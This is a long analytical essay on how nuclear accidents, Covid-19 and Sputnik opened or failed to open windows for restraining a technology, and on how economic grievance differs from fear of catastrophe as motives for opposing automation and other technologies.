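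Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that many windows for policy change open, but most close before anyone can use them. Policymakers tend to turn to another problem before they have had time to work out a solution from scratch, so somebody may need to prepare one in advance. Those who miss the chance "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along", in Kingdon's words, quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*.

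Kingdon meant his theory to explain how issues reach the agenda, and other scholars later extended it to what governments then decide. DeLeo and colleagues cite a review of more than 300 articles which found that researchers shared Kingdon's vocabulary but not his definitions. If a law passed, researchers can easily say afterwards that the window was open, and if it did not, they can say that one of the streams was missing.

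Thomas Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, compared natural disasters with industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated debate in their field. What happened next depended on organised groups, some of which tried to expand the issue while others tried to contain it, as an industry does when it presents an accident as one operator's mistake. An event can therefore lead to no change because nobody is organised to use it, or because the people who prefer the existing policy are stronger. Birkland later acknowledged in *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process* that his original models had concentrated on the features of the event and neglected the state of policy and politics when it happened.

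American rules on medical experiments show how much it can matter to have a safeguard ready before a scandal. In 1964 the public learned that researchers in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. AI Impacts records that more research hospitals then set up committees to review experiments, as the National Institutes of Health had already done at its own hospital. Two more scandals followed, over the deliberate infection of mentally ill children with hepatitis at Willowbrook in New York and over the Tuskegee syphilis study. Because some hospitals already had review committees, Congress had a model to build on when it responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which led to review boards at every institution that received federal research money.

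### How much did Three Mile Island change?

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault and a series of operator mistakes melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island. About 140,000 people left the area. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the roughly 2 million people around the plant received an average of about 1 millirem of radiation above the usual background, compared with about 6 millirem from a chest X-ray.

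The Three Mile Island accident was more frightening because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. According to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024), President Jimmy Carter, who had worked on naval reactors, privately called the accident minor. He reportedly would not say so in public because he feared how the antinuclear wing of his party would react.

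The Three Mile Island accident changed safety regulation. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* lists sweeping changes to operator training, emergency planning and radiation protection, as well as stricter supervision by the commission. In December 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance.

The Three Mile Island accident's effect on the number of reactors is much harder to establish. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the accident, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that about 40% of all American reactor cancellations happened before 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after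 1973.

Koomey and Hultman think that economic and structural problems explain more of the decline of US nuclear power than the Three Mile Island accident does. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year from around 1960, but after the oil shocks of the 1970s it grew by only about 3%. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30 to 41% more. Interest rates reached about 20% at around the time of the accident, which is a serious problem for a power station that earns nothing until it is finished. A 1978 law also encouraged independent companies to sell electricity, so investors increasingly bore the risk of cost overruns that utilities had been able to pass on to customers.

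Poberejsky and Gex think the accident mattered far more. They used synthetic control, which combines other countries into a weighted average that resembles the United States before 1979. The United States has about 200 fewer reactors today than this average, which stands in for the country without the accident. They also point out that utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident.

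The 32 abandoned reactors are better evidence than the 200 missing ones. The synthetic control measures how far the United States fell behind other countries, but that gap may include the effects of other American problems of the same years, including the spare capacity and the 1978 law. It is also hard to see who would have bought the missing reactors' electricity. When Poberejsky and Gex extrapolate from patents and reactor sizes, they get an American grid with nearly five times its actual capacity, which they then have to scale back to what the country needed.

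The accident probably ended work on some half-built reactors and made it harder for the industry to recover when interest rates fell. But it cannot explain why utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors the year before it happened.

Outside the United States, the Three Mile Island accident had its clearest effect in Sweden, where the government called a referendum that led to a decision to phase out nuclear power by 2010. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) discusses research by the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who concluded that Sweden would not have held the referendum without the accident. He also found that the parties acted mainly to protect their image and short-term interests. After the referendum, the government allowed utilities to fuel new plants and build others, and Swedish reactors were still running after 2010.

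### Chernobyl and its two conventions

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was a much larger disaster. About 30 people died within three months, and the World Health Organization has estimated that about 9,000 more would die of cancer, although others dispute this figure. The Soviet authorities did not tell the world about the accident until monitors in Sweden detected the fallout two days later.

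Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had agreed two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires countries to report accidents that could affect their neighbours, and the other arranges assistance in a radiological emergency. The accident had exposed a specific gap in international law, since the Soviet Union had been under no obligation to warn Sweden. The IAEA already employed nuclear experts and treaty drafters, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Three Mile Island had not led to a treaty, but the American inspection institute founded after it in 1979 became the model for an association that plant operators around the world set up after Chernobyl.

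Neither convention stopped anyone from building a reactor. National decisions did more to restrain nuclear power, but they varied. Italy closed all four of its plants after a 1987 referendum. Finland halted its plans for new construction but was building again by 2005. Sweden's governing coalition did not speed up the phase-out, despite immense public pressure. GZERO Media (2026) reports that worldwide nuclear capacity kept rising, but more slowly.

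Csereklyei used annual data from 31 countries between 1965 and 2009 to test whether the capacity of reactors under construction fell after Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and a 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland, allowing for energy consumption and economic conditions. Only Chernobyl had a worldwide effect, and in some groups of countries it wore off after ten to thirty years. An earlier study by Matthew Fuhrmann, which used a different kind of model, found a significant effect for Three Mile Island as well, so the evidence on that accident is less settled than the evidence on Chernobyl.

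*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) counts the reactors operating in 34 countries. Before Chernobyl, the average democracy added about one reactor a year. Immediately afterwards, this fell to less than one every two years, and later to almost none. The decline was much smaller in countries that were not democracies.

The immediate drop after Chernobyl is weaker evidence of the accident's effect than it seems, because reactors take many years to build. By about 1980, an American reactor took an average of twelve years. American utilities had placed their last order in 1978, so the lack of new American reactors in the late 1980s was mostly the result of decisions made long before Chernobyl. Csereklyei's measure is better here because construction can stop soon after a government or a utility changes its mind.

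Makarin and colleagues have more persuasive evidence about who made use of the Chernobyl accident. They matched campaign donations from fossil fuel companies with votes in Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. Before the accident, politicians who received more of this money were no more likely to vote against nuclear power. Afterwards they were more likely to do so, especially when the vote was close. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other public safety issues.

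These are correlations in a preliminary draft, and donors may have picked politicians who were already changing their minds. But the correlations fit Birkland's account of how groups draw more people into an issue after an event. Coal miners had a reason to oppose nuclear power well before 1986, because it threatened their jobs, and Chernobyl gave them another that people outside the coalfields could share.

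Living near Chernobyl did not produce lasting opposition to nuclear power. Ukraine's 1989 protests were large because people associated nuclear power with Soviet rule, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*. After independence the country badly needed the energy, and its reactors now supply more than half of its electricity. A writer for the Kennan Institute observes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by the memory of it than those further away.

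### Fukushima and the German phase-out

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. One modeling estimate is 130 eventual cancer deaths, which would be too few to detect. Japan suspended operations at all 54 of its reactors and later restarted some.

Germany is about 9,000 kilometres from Fukushima. Its government cancelled planned extensions to its reactors' lives within three days of the 2011 accident, and within three months it committed to closing all of them by 2022. The last ones shut down in April 2023.

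Germany after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 was an unusually good example of a policy window. An earlier government had decided in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had reversed that decision shortly before the accident, so she could return to the old policy instead of devising a new one. The country also had a large antinuclear movement and a strong Green party, and Baden-Württemberg, a state with several reactors, was due to hold an election later that month.

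Other governments carried on with nuclear power. China now operates 61 reactors and is building nearly 40 more, according to Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026).

Surveys soon after the Fukushima accident suggested that people nearer to Japan reacted more strongly. In May 2011 the polling company Ipsos MORI asked opponents of nuclear power in 24 countries whether the accident had influenced their view. NucNet's *Public opinion influenced by Fukushima-Daiichi, says global survey* reports that 66% of opponents in South Korea said the accident had decided their view, compared with 52% in Japan, 16% in Poland and 10% in Sweden.

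*Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* used a larger survey, of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries. Support for nuclear power fell more in countries that were closer to Fukushima or were building new reactors. The drop did not depend on press freedom or on whether a country already produced nuclear power. The press freedom result is surprising if news coverage turns an accident into a focusing event.

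Both surveys relied on people's accounts, after the accident, of how their opinions had changed, and people may misremember how much they liked nuclear power beforehand. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* avoided this problem by using polls from 1996 to 2016 in at least 23 countries. Apart from how much a country depended on nuclear energy, its circumstances explained little of the change in opinion in these polls. This casts some doubt on the importance of distance and conflicts with the finding that a country's existing use of nuclear power was irrelevant.

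The differences between individual countries are clearer than the general pattern. Poortinga (2013) found that support for nuclear power collapsed in Japan, while British attitudes were "remarkably robust". In Gallup polls cited by Makarin and colleagues, support in the United States fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, but many other things could have changed people's minds over those six years.

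Public opinion also doesn't fully explain policy. South Korea kept building reactors even though two thirds of the country's opponents of nuclear power said Fukushima was the reason for their views. Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power owed more to its political parties and the existing phase-out plan than to an unusually large shock.

### Covid-19 and research on dangerous viruses

The virus that causes Covid-19 may have passed naturally from animals to people, or it may have escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. If it escaped, one obvious response would be to restrict gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that can make it more infectious or more deadly. By December 2023, AI Impacts had found some efforts to ban this research but no significant change in policy.

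Governments had previously acted on much less. In 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories that made nobody ill, the United States stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. It resumed funding in 2017. Covid-19 was incomparably worse than those lapses, but everyone knew who was responsible for the lapses, while the origin of the pandemic became a dispute between governments and between political parties. Virologists were also the people best qualified to propose new rules, and many of them stood to lose by them. (That had not prevented Paul Berg's committee from asking for a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974.)

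The United States tightened its policy in May 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern. The order also told agencies to suspend funding for such research at home until a new policy was ready. Scientists had not settled where the COVID-19 virus came from. The main change was that the government had become more willing to believe it leaked from a laboratory. In Kingdon's terms, the political stream had changed about five years after the problem appeared.

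The same month, WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement after more than three years of negotiation. It covers preparation for outbreaks and the sharing of vaccines and other medical supplies, but it does not ban gain-of-function experiments. It is legally binding on countries that ratify it, but the WHO cannot enforce it, the United States is not taking part, and the negotiators postponed the details of how countries should share pathogen samples.

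### Five conditions for an international agreement

Some writers on AI governance have used these cases to work out when a warning shot leads to a treaty. One list has five conditions:

- An existing institution has the expertise and the standing to bring governments together.
- People can clearly attribute the harm to a cause.
- The harm crosses borders, so several countries have a stake in preventing a repetition.
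- The politics are aligned, meaning that governments have compatible incentives and rivalry does not get in the way.
- Somebody has a technical or legal solution ready.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the WHO |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Very little | Yes |
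| Political alignment | Little interest in a treaty | Yes | Weak | Weak |
| Ready solution | Mainly for domestic use | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| International result | Voluntary inspections | Two conventions within five months | Non-binding action plan | Binding but weak agreement after five years |
| National restraint | Stricter US rules, Swedish phase-out decision | Italian closures, Finnish pause | German closures, Japanese shutdown | Little until the US order of 2025 |

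Chernobyl met all five conditions on the list and led to treaties within months, whereas Three Mile Island and Fukushima lacked several of them and led to no treaty. But the conditions came from a comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19, so it is not surprising that they fit those cases. A handful of cases also cannot show which conditions matter, because five yes-or-no conditions can be combined in 32 ways. For example, the IAEA existed at the time of all three reactor accidents, so its existence cannot explain why only Chernobyl led to treaties. Fallout over other countries is a more likely explanation.

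It is especially easy to conclude that political interests were aligned once we know the outcome. An observer in April 1986 would have seen two Cold War rivals, one of them concealing a nuclear disaster. We might not say their interests were aligned if we didn't know that they signed two conventions that September. A fair test would have people judge each condition before they knew the outcome.

Fukushima is a better test of the list than the other disasters because it played only a small part in the original comparison. It had the same severity rating as Chernobyl but caused little harm outside Japan, and it led to a non-binding plan, as the list would predict. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test also fits fairly well, since the cause was clear and the harm was international, but the superpowers took nine years to agree on a partial test ban.

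Covid-19 contradicts the strictest version of the list. Governments adopted a binding agreement even though they disputed the cause of the pandemic and the United States and China were on bad terms. The agreement was arguably slow and weak, so the conditions may predict only how quickly governments act and how much they agree to, which is a more plausible but vaguer claim. The dispute over the virus's origin also mattered less for this agreement than it would for a ban on experiments, because countries can prepare for the next pandemic without agreeing how the last one started.

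Governments sometimes sign treaties without a disaster to prompt them. They agreed to keep Antarctica demilitarised in 1959 and to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967, before a disaster had happened in either place.

A more serious limitation for the study of restraint is that the five conditions are about international agreements. The Chernobyl conventions did not limit how many reactors a country could build. Germany closed all of its reactors without a treaty and without suffering any harm from Fukushima. The closures depended on an organised opposition, an existing plan and politicians who had something to gain. Kingdon and Birkland are therefore more useful than the five conditions for explaining why a particular country holds back.

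### When a shock speeds a technology up

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 harmed no one, but the rocket that carried the satellite could also have carried a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within a year, the US government had founded the space agency NASA and the military research agency now known as DARPA, and Congress had voted money for teaching science. The launch did not lead either country to give up long-range missiles.

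A "Sputnik moment" now means an event that makes a country feel it must act, especially because a competitor has a technology it lacks. Such an event can open a policy window just as an accident can, but the people with proposals ready are likely to be those who want to build more. The response depends on whether people see the technology or the rival as the threat, and they can draw opposite conclusions from the same event, as Nehru and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff did after Castle Bravo. A disaster involving a foreign AI system could divide people in the same way.

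Even when a shock leads to restraint, governments may restrain the wrong thing. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced waves of a similar height, but it shut down safely. It stood on higher ground behind a sea wall of 14.7 metres, while the wall at Fukushima was 5.7 metres high. The most direct lesson was that coastal plants needed better protection from flooding, and that lesson had little relevance to reactors in southern Germany.

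Germany replaced some of the lost electricity by burning more fossil fuel. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha put the social cost of the German closures after Fukushima at three to eight billion euros a year, largely because of air pollution. Makarin and colleagues extend the argument to the whole world, estimating that the slowdown in nuclear construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life through dirtier air. They warn against taking this number literally, and it is probably much too high, because it attributes to Chernobyl a drop in reactor orders that began in the 1970s. They also could not put a value on the meltdowns that may have been avoided.

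They also found, without relying on that estimate, that countries that stopped building reactors kept many of their old ones running past the planned retirement date because they still needed electricity. Older reactors have more accidents, so fear of another Chernobyl may have left some democracies with a more dangerous set of reactors than they would otherwise have had.

European leaders have begun to reconsider their cuts to nuclear power. By April 2026, when the war in Iran had renewed interest in it, Ursula von der Leyen was calling the cuts a "strategic mistake" and promoting measures to encourage new plants.

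## How do the two motives differ in who acts, what they demand and what would satisfy them?

In 1986 a coal miner and an anxious parent might both have wanted the same nuclear plant closed. A secure job or a good pension could have ended the miner's objection, but neither would have made the parent feel safer. People with an economic motive usually have more reason to organise and are easier to satisfy. People who fear a catastrophe may collectively have far more at stake, but each has little selfish reason to act, and stopping the technology in one place may not protect them.

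### Who has a reason to organise?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often won't form a group to pursue it, contrary to what many political scientists had assumed. If a campaign keeps a machine out of a trade, every worker in the trade benefits, including those who took no part. A self-interested worker would rather leave the campaigning to others, and if they all do, no campaign takes place.

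Olson thought small groups could escape this problem because one member might gain enough to pay for the whole effort and because members would notice who wasn't helping. A large group needs rewards or penalties for individuals, which he called selective incentives. For example, a union can give strike pay only to its members or persuade an employer to hire nobody else.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated on a few people or diffuse, meaning shared by many. He argued that a policy passes easily when its benefits are concentrated and its costs are diffuse, because the losers hardly notice. He called this client politics. When the benefits are diffuse and the costs are concentrated, the few who bear the costs fight hard, and the policy usually needs an "entrepreneur" to speak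 for the unorganised majority. His example was Ralph Nader, who campaigned for safer cars.

To compare the two motives, suppose a new machine costs 10,000 workers their $40,000-a-year wages and saves each of 300 million buyers $2 a year. Suppose also that a different technology exposes 300 million people to a 1% risk of death, and no single person's protest can change that risk.

| Group | Number of people | Stake for each person | Combined stake |
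|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10,000 | Lose $40,000 a year | $400 million a year |
| Buyers | 300 million | Gain $2 a year | $600 million a year |
| People at risk | 300 million | 1% risk of death | 3 million expected deaths |

Together, the buyers gain $200 million a year more than the workers lose, but each buyer gains only $2, and nobody will give up an afternoon to defend that. Each worker stands to lose $40,000, which is 20,000 times as much. If the workers gave 1% of their threatened wages to a campaign, they would raise $4 million a year. The buyers could match this with less than two cents each, but collecting the money would cost more than they gave.

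Even so, the workers have Olson's problem. If each worker who joins the campaign raises its chance of success by one in 10,000, joining is worth $4 a year to that worker, much less than a day's pay. Workers may still act together because they know one another and can shame or threaten anyone who doesn't help. The framework knitters of 1811 enforced solidarity by smashing frames.

There are as many people at risk as buyers, but their position is different. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a worker loses in two years. For everyone at risk combined, it is worth $30 trillion, which the workers would take 75,000 years to lose. Yet a purely selfish person has no reason to protest, because by assumption one person's protest would make no difference. Even if one protester had a one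 in 300 million chance of removing the danger, that chance would be worth only about a thirtieth of a cent to them.

The calculation changes for someone who also cares about strangers. A one in 300 million chance of preventing 3 million expected deaths saves, on average, a hundredth of a life, which many people would think worth an afternoon. So we should expect a movement against a future catastrophe to attract people who act from conscience and people whose position gives them unusual influence. Paul Berg's 1974 committee had much better odds of making a difference than an ordinary protester, because its members could themselves stop doing the experiments.

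In Wilson's terms, restraining a technology to prevent a catastrophe is entrepreneurial politics, because everyone is safer and a few developers bear most of the burden. He thought political entrepreneurs often relied on a scandal or crisis to rouse the public, which is one reason a warning shot might help them. Protecting workers from a machine looks more like client politics, in which a small group benefits and the burden is spread widely, except that the workers' employers also have a large stake and are usually better organised.

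A recent experiment shows how few people act even when acting is easy. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about automation and AI (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Almost 43% said they intended to sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% of the sample signed one through a link at the end of the survey. Olson would predict this, although some people may have said they would sign only to please the researchers. Just over half of those who signed chose a petition that asked the government both to promote the technology and to protect workers from it.

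### What would settle the matter?

Workers usually attack a machine that is in use or about to be, because a laboratory prototype doesn't cost anyone their wages. People who fear a catastrophe may have to oppose the research itself, because it might be too late to object once somebody had made, for example, a mirror-image bacterium. They are then in the awkward position of trying to stop experiments that have not hurt anyone, as the Saami Council did with Harvard's balloon flight.

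Money could settle the workers' complaint in the invented example. A tax of $1.50 on each buyer would raise $450 million a year, enough to replace all the lost wages, and each buyer would still be 50 cents better off. Economists often judge a change by whether the winners could compensate the losers. But the winners may never pay, and a worker who doubts they will has good reason to resist the machine.

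Paying people to accept the risk of death is much less practical. Giving $100,000 each to 300 million people would cost $30 trillion, and nobody could pay compensation after a disaster that killed everybody. Survivors of smaller disasters can claim it, as the Marshall Islanders did after Castle Bravo.

Evidence of safety can satisfy people who fear a catastrophe, as it did with recombinant DNA, but it doesn't help workers who stand to lose their jobs. The shearing frame threatened the Yorkshire croppers' work because it worked well.

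The two groups also differ in what they gain from a local victory. Farm labourers who kept threshing machines out of their own parish had more work that winter, even if farms in the next county kept using them. Someone who fears a disaster that could spread around the world gains much less when one country gives up the technology, because the work can continue elsewhere. A local victory still helps if few places can do the work, or if it gives people time to make the technology safer. The danger from a reactor accident is partly local, so closing a nearby plant gives people some protection even if other countries keep theirs.

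The economic motive tends to fade as people adapt. Displaced workers find other jobs, retire or die, and their children never enter the trade. This is little comfort to the workers, but it means an employer can sometimes wait for the opposition to end. A catastrophic danger can last as long as the technology does. If the 1% risk in the example recurred every year, a person would have about a 40% chance of dying from it within 50 years. But opposition can fade even while the danger remains, as the antinuclear campaign did after 1963.

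### "I am hungry" and "I am afraid"

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck thought a whole society could move from one of these motives towards the other. In *Risk Society* (1992, first published in German in 1986), he summed up the driving force of class society as "I am hungry!" and that of risk society as "I am afraid!" People in a class society argue about how to share wealth, while those in a risk society argue about how to avoid the dangers of producing it, such as radiation and toxic chemicals.

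Hungry people can see what they lack and who has it, and they can demand a fairer share. Frightened people mainly want to prevent the worst, so Beck called their goals "negative and defensive". The danger they fear may also be invisible. Beck thought visible need would usually get more attention than invisible risks, which would grow because they were neglected. He accused governments and companies of playing up the threat of job losses to keep pollution rules weak, which sets the economic motive against the fear of disaster.

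Beck expected shared danger to unite people who would normally be opponents. Pollution can reach the rich as well as the poor, and he described how pesticides that wealthy countries sold abroad came back to them in fruit, cocoa and tea. People of different classes, parties and ages were already forming citizens' groups against nuclear energy and toxic waste. But he doubted that "everyone" could act politically as industrial workers had, and he wondered if anxiety was "a very shaky foundation for political movements" and if a little contrary information might destroy them.

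The antinuclear marches of the early 1980s suggest that he was too doubtful that anxiety could mobilise people. He had better reason to ask how long it would hold them together. His contrast also describes two motives better than it describes successive historical periods, since the Tokyo petitioners of 1954 had both motives.

Fear of a catastrophe usually requires people to accept more theory than an economic grievance does, but the grievance requires some too. A thresher with no work in January still has to decide what caused his unemployment. When a modern factory closes, its employees know they have lost their jobs but may not know how much to blame machines, imports or bad management.

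*Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science* by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes studies of why people fear some dangers more than others. Participants rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on qualities such as how new they were and how well people could control them. Many of these qualities tended to occur together, so Slovic and his colleagues reduced them to two main factors.

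One factor was dread, which was higher for hazards that people felt they could not control and thought might kill many people at once. The other was how unknown the hazard seemed, which was higher for dangers that were new, hard to observe or slow to cause harm. Dread was the better guide to public opinion. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' judgements followed expected deaths more closely. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth.

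This can be compatible with Beck's view that people overlook invisible dangers, because Slovic measured how people rated hazards when a researcher asked about them. A person can rate a danger as terrible and then go back to worrying about the rent. Slovic also thought that an accident's influence depended on what it seemed to reveal about future risk. A train crash may kill many people without changing public opinion of trains, because people already understand the risk. A small accident with an unfamiliar technology can make people expect worse ones, which helps explain why Three Mile Island caused so much alarm.

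Slovic studied threats to life and health, so his results are not direct evidence of how people judge the risk of unemployment. By his criteria, though, losing a job to a machine would probably produce less dread than a nuclear accident, because it is familiar, rarely fatal and usually affects a limited number of people at a time.

### Should we believe the worse forecast?

People who fear an unprecedented disaster often can't say how likely it is. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that they may be right to demand restraint anyway. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), he proposed that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, we should give priority to the worse one.

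His argument starts from the reach of modern technology. Older ethical systems could concentrate on how people treated their neighbours, because few actions affected anyone further away. Technology now affects people all over the world and those not yet born, and our power to act has outgrown our ability to foresee the results. Evolution works through small changes, so no single mistake matters much, but engineers take much larger steps and may not get the chance to correct a serious error.

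Jonas also thought that fear could teach people what they value, because they often understand it only when they imagine losing it. He therefore recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which people deliberately picture the disaster. He accepted that people may gamble with their own lives, and that a leader may risk a great deal to save a country from something worse, but he held that nobody may stake the existence of humanity merely to make life better.

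In the worked example, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits is enough to reject a saving of $2 a year at a 1% risk of death. If each life is valued at $10 million, the saving would offset a risk of one in five million. Below that level, the comparison favours the technology. Jonas would still reject it if the risk was human extinction, because he thought that no ordinary benefit could justify the gamble. His rule also applies when nobody can estimate the probability.

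The standard objection is that restraint can also have a terrible worst case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised it against strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that, taken literally, they would forbid both acting and failing to act. The cuts to nuclear power after Chernobyl, for example, created other dangers. People can also imagine a catastrophe from almost any invention, so someone has to decide which forecasts are plausible enough to take seriously. That requires at least a rough judgement of probability, which Jonas had hoped to avoid.

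The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower rule, which gives priority to the worst case only when the threat is realistic, nobody can assign reliable probabilities and people have relatively little to gain by taking the risk. This version is more convincing, and it fits mirror-image bacteria well because people would lose little by never making them. It is less useful for a technology that might prevent some disasters and cause others. Neither version helps a worker whose loss is nearly certain but limited.

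### Do people threatened by automation want it slowed?

Most people surveyed about workplace automation have not wanted to slow it down, even when they expected it to destroy jobs. People who worry about their own jobs are more willing to slow it down, and some of them seem to prefer that to compensation.

Far more people worry about jobs in general than about their own. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority of people in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects.

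The clearest evidence on public support for slowing technology down comes from Spain. In late 2018, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, surveyed 3,100 people of working age. They asked roughly a third of the respondents how technological change at work would affect their own job prospects over the next five years. About 53% expected positive effects and almost 19% expected negative ones. In a control group that went straight to the policy questions, 66% wanted the government to speed up the adoption of new technology at work, and less than 5% wanted to slow it down.

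The worried minority was more in favor of slowing down. On a five-point scale from "accelerate a lot" to "slow down a lot", the most worried people were just over one point closer to slowing down than the least worried, allowing for income, occupation and other differences. But they were no more likely to support higher unemployment benefits or social spending. How easily a machine could do someone's job mattered much less than whether that person was worried about it.

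The Spanish survey also included an experiment to test whether worry caused these preferences. Some people answered questions about technology before giving their views on policy, while others first answered questions about trade or the environment, or none at all. Only the technology group had said how worried they were about technology, so Gallego and colleagues used their answers to train a model that predicted who would be worried in the other groups. Thinking about technology made the predicted worriers more supportive of slowing it down. It had no such effect on the optimists, and there was no strong evidence that it changed anyone's support for redistribution. The experiment drew attention to existing worries, so it cannot show how the optimists would react if they lost their jobs.

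Three American experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang found even less hostility to machines. Telling people about the threat of automation did not reduce their opposition to globalisation or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for the change, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), a notice about her paper of the same name. She told Axios, in *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), that right-wing populism was "not only an economic story" and that people might feel threatened by immigrants and foreign workers. These findings show that people did not shift the blame to automation when they learned about it, but they are weaker evidence of whether people would restrain the machines themselves.

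Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, did find a reaction, but it differed by party. When she told Americans about jobs lost to technology, Republicans became more likely to demand tighter limits on immigration and Democrats more likely to support higher tariffs. Both remained reluctant to restrict technology. An average for the whole population can therefore hide these changes.

Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, tested whether people react differently to layoffs when they know machines are the cause. She gave 2,977 Americans a short article about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20% of its workers. Some read that machines would do the work, and others read no explanation. On average, the explanation did not increase support for taxing or regulating companies, helping the unemployed, or limiting trade and immigration. People who read about the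 machines were more likely to think the company was justified. They became more anxious about American jobs in general but no more anxious about their own.

Ladreit also looked at people who said they had already lost work to robots or foreign competition. When given no explanation for the layoffs, they were more likely than others to support limits on trade and immigration. The difference disappeared when they read that machines were responsible. This suggests that even people who have lost work may oppose the wrong thing because they misunderstand why they lost it.

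Consumers may also make automation seem more acceptable without organising to defend it. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. People were much more likely to think a company's decision to automate was fair if it cut prices by 20 to 50%, and prices influenced them more than jobs or wages did. The $2 saving in the worked example would presumably have less effect. Retraining was the most popular policy, whatever people had read about the costs and benefits.

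Research in other countries does not fully support the Spanish finding that worried people reject compensation. *Policy interventions for the future of work* (Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner, 2025) surveyed 1,035 Australians and found that those concerned about displacement supported a basic income, taxes on technology companies, and education and training. *Slowing Down or Adapting to Technological Progress?* (Fan, Ning and He, 2024), an experiment in China, found that people preferred training to robot taxes, limits on robot numbers or unemployment benefits. Some Chinese workers may see little to fear, as *Little to Lose* (Wu and Sun) reports that manufacturing workers there considered themselves beneficiaries of new technology.

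Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions. The Spanish survey asked directly about slowing technology down, while many of the others offered training, taxes or benefits. But people also seem to react differently when the threat is personal. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Massimo Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected their views on taxing automation and regulating AI, but not on ordinary redistribution. This is closer to the Spanish results than to those of the experiments that described job losses at somebody else's company.

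If a personal threat matters this much, we can infer little about what would happen after large job losses from the small number of people who wanted to slow technology in 2018. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, notes that citizens have views on slowing technology and protecting work as well as on compensation. It leaves open whether political parties will take up those views.

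### Where the motives blur

The two motives differ most clearly when a worker has already lost wages and the catastrophe has not yet happened. But many people with an economic motive are also afraid of the future, and they rely on a forecast much as opponents of a future disaster do. Gallego and colleagues asked people to imagine their job prospects in five years, and most respondents to the German and American survey by Arntz and colleagues feared for employment in general.

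The two motives become harder to separate as the expected job losses grow. If a machine replaces 10,000 workers, they can organise, look for other work or ask its buyers for compensation. But if people expect machines to replace most workers in every country, the losses are spread widely and retraining may not help. Keeping the machines out of one town would do little good if its businesses had to compete with automated ones elsewhere. Mass unemployment differs from extinction because it could leave people alive and able to share what the machines produced. But its opponents would face many of the same difficulties in organising as people who fear extinction.

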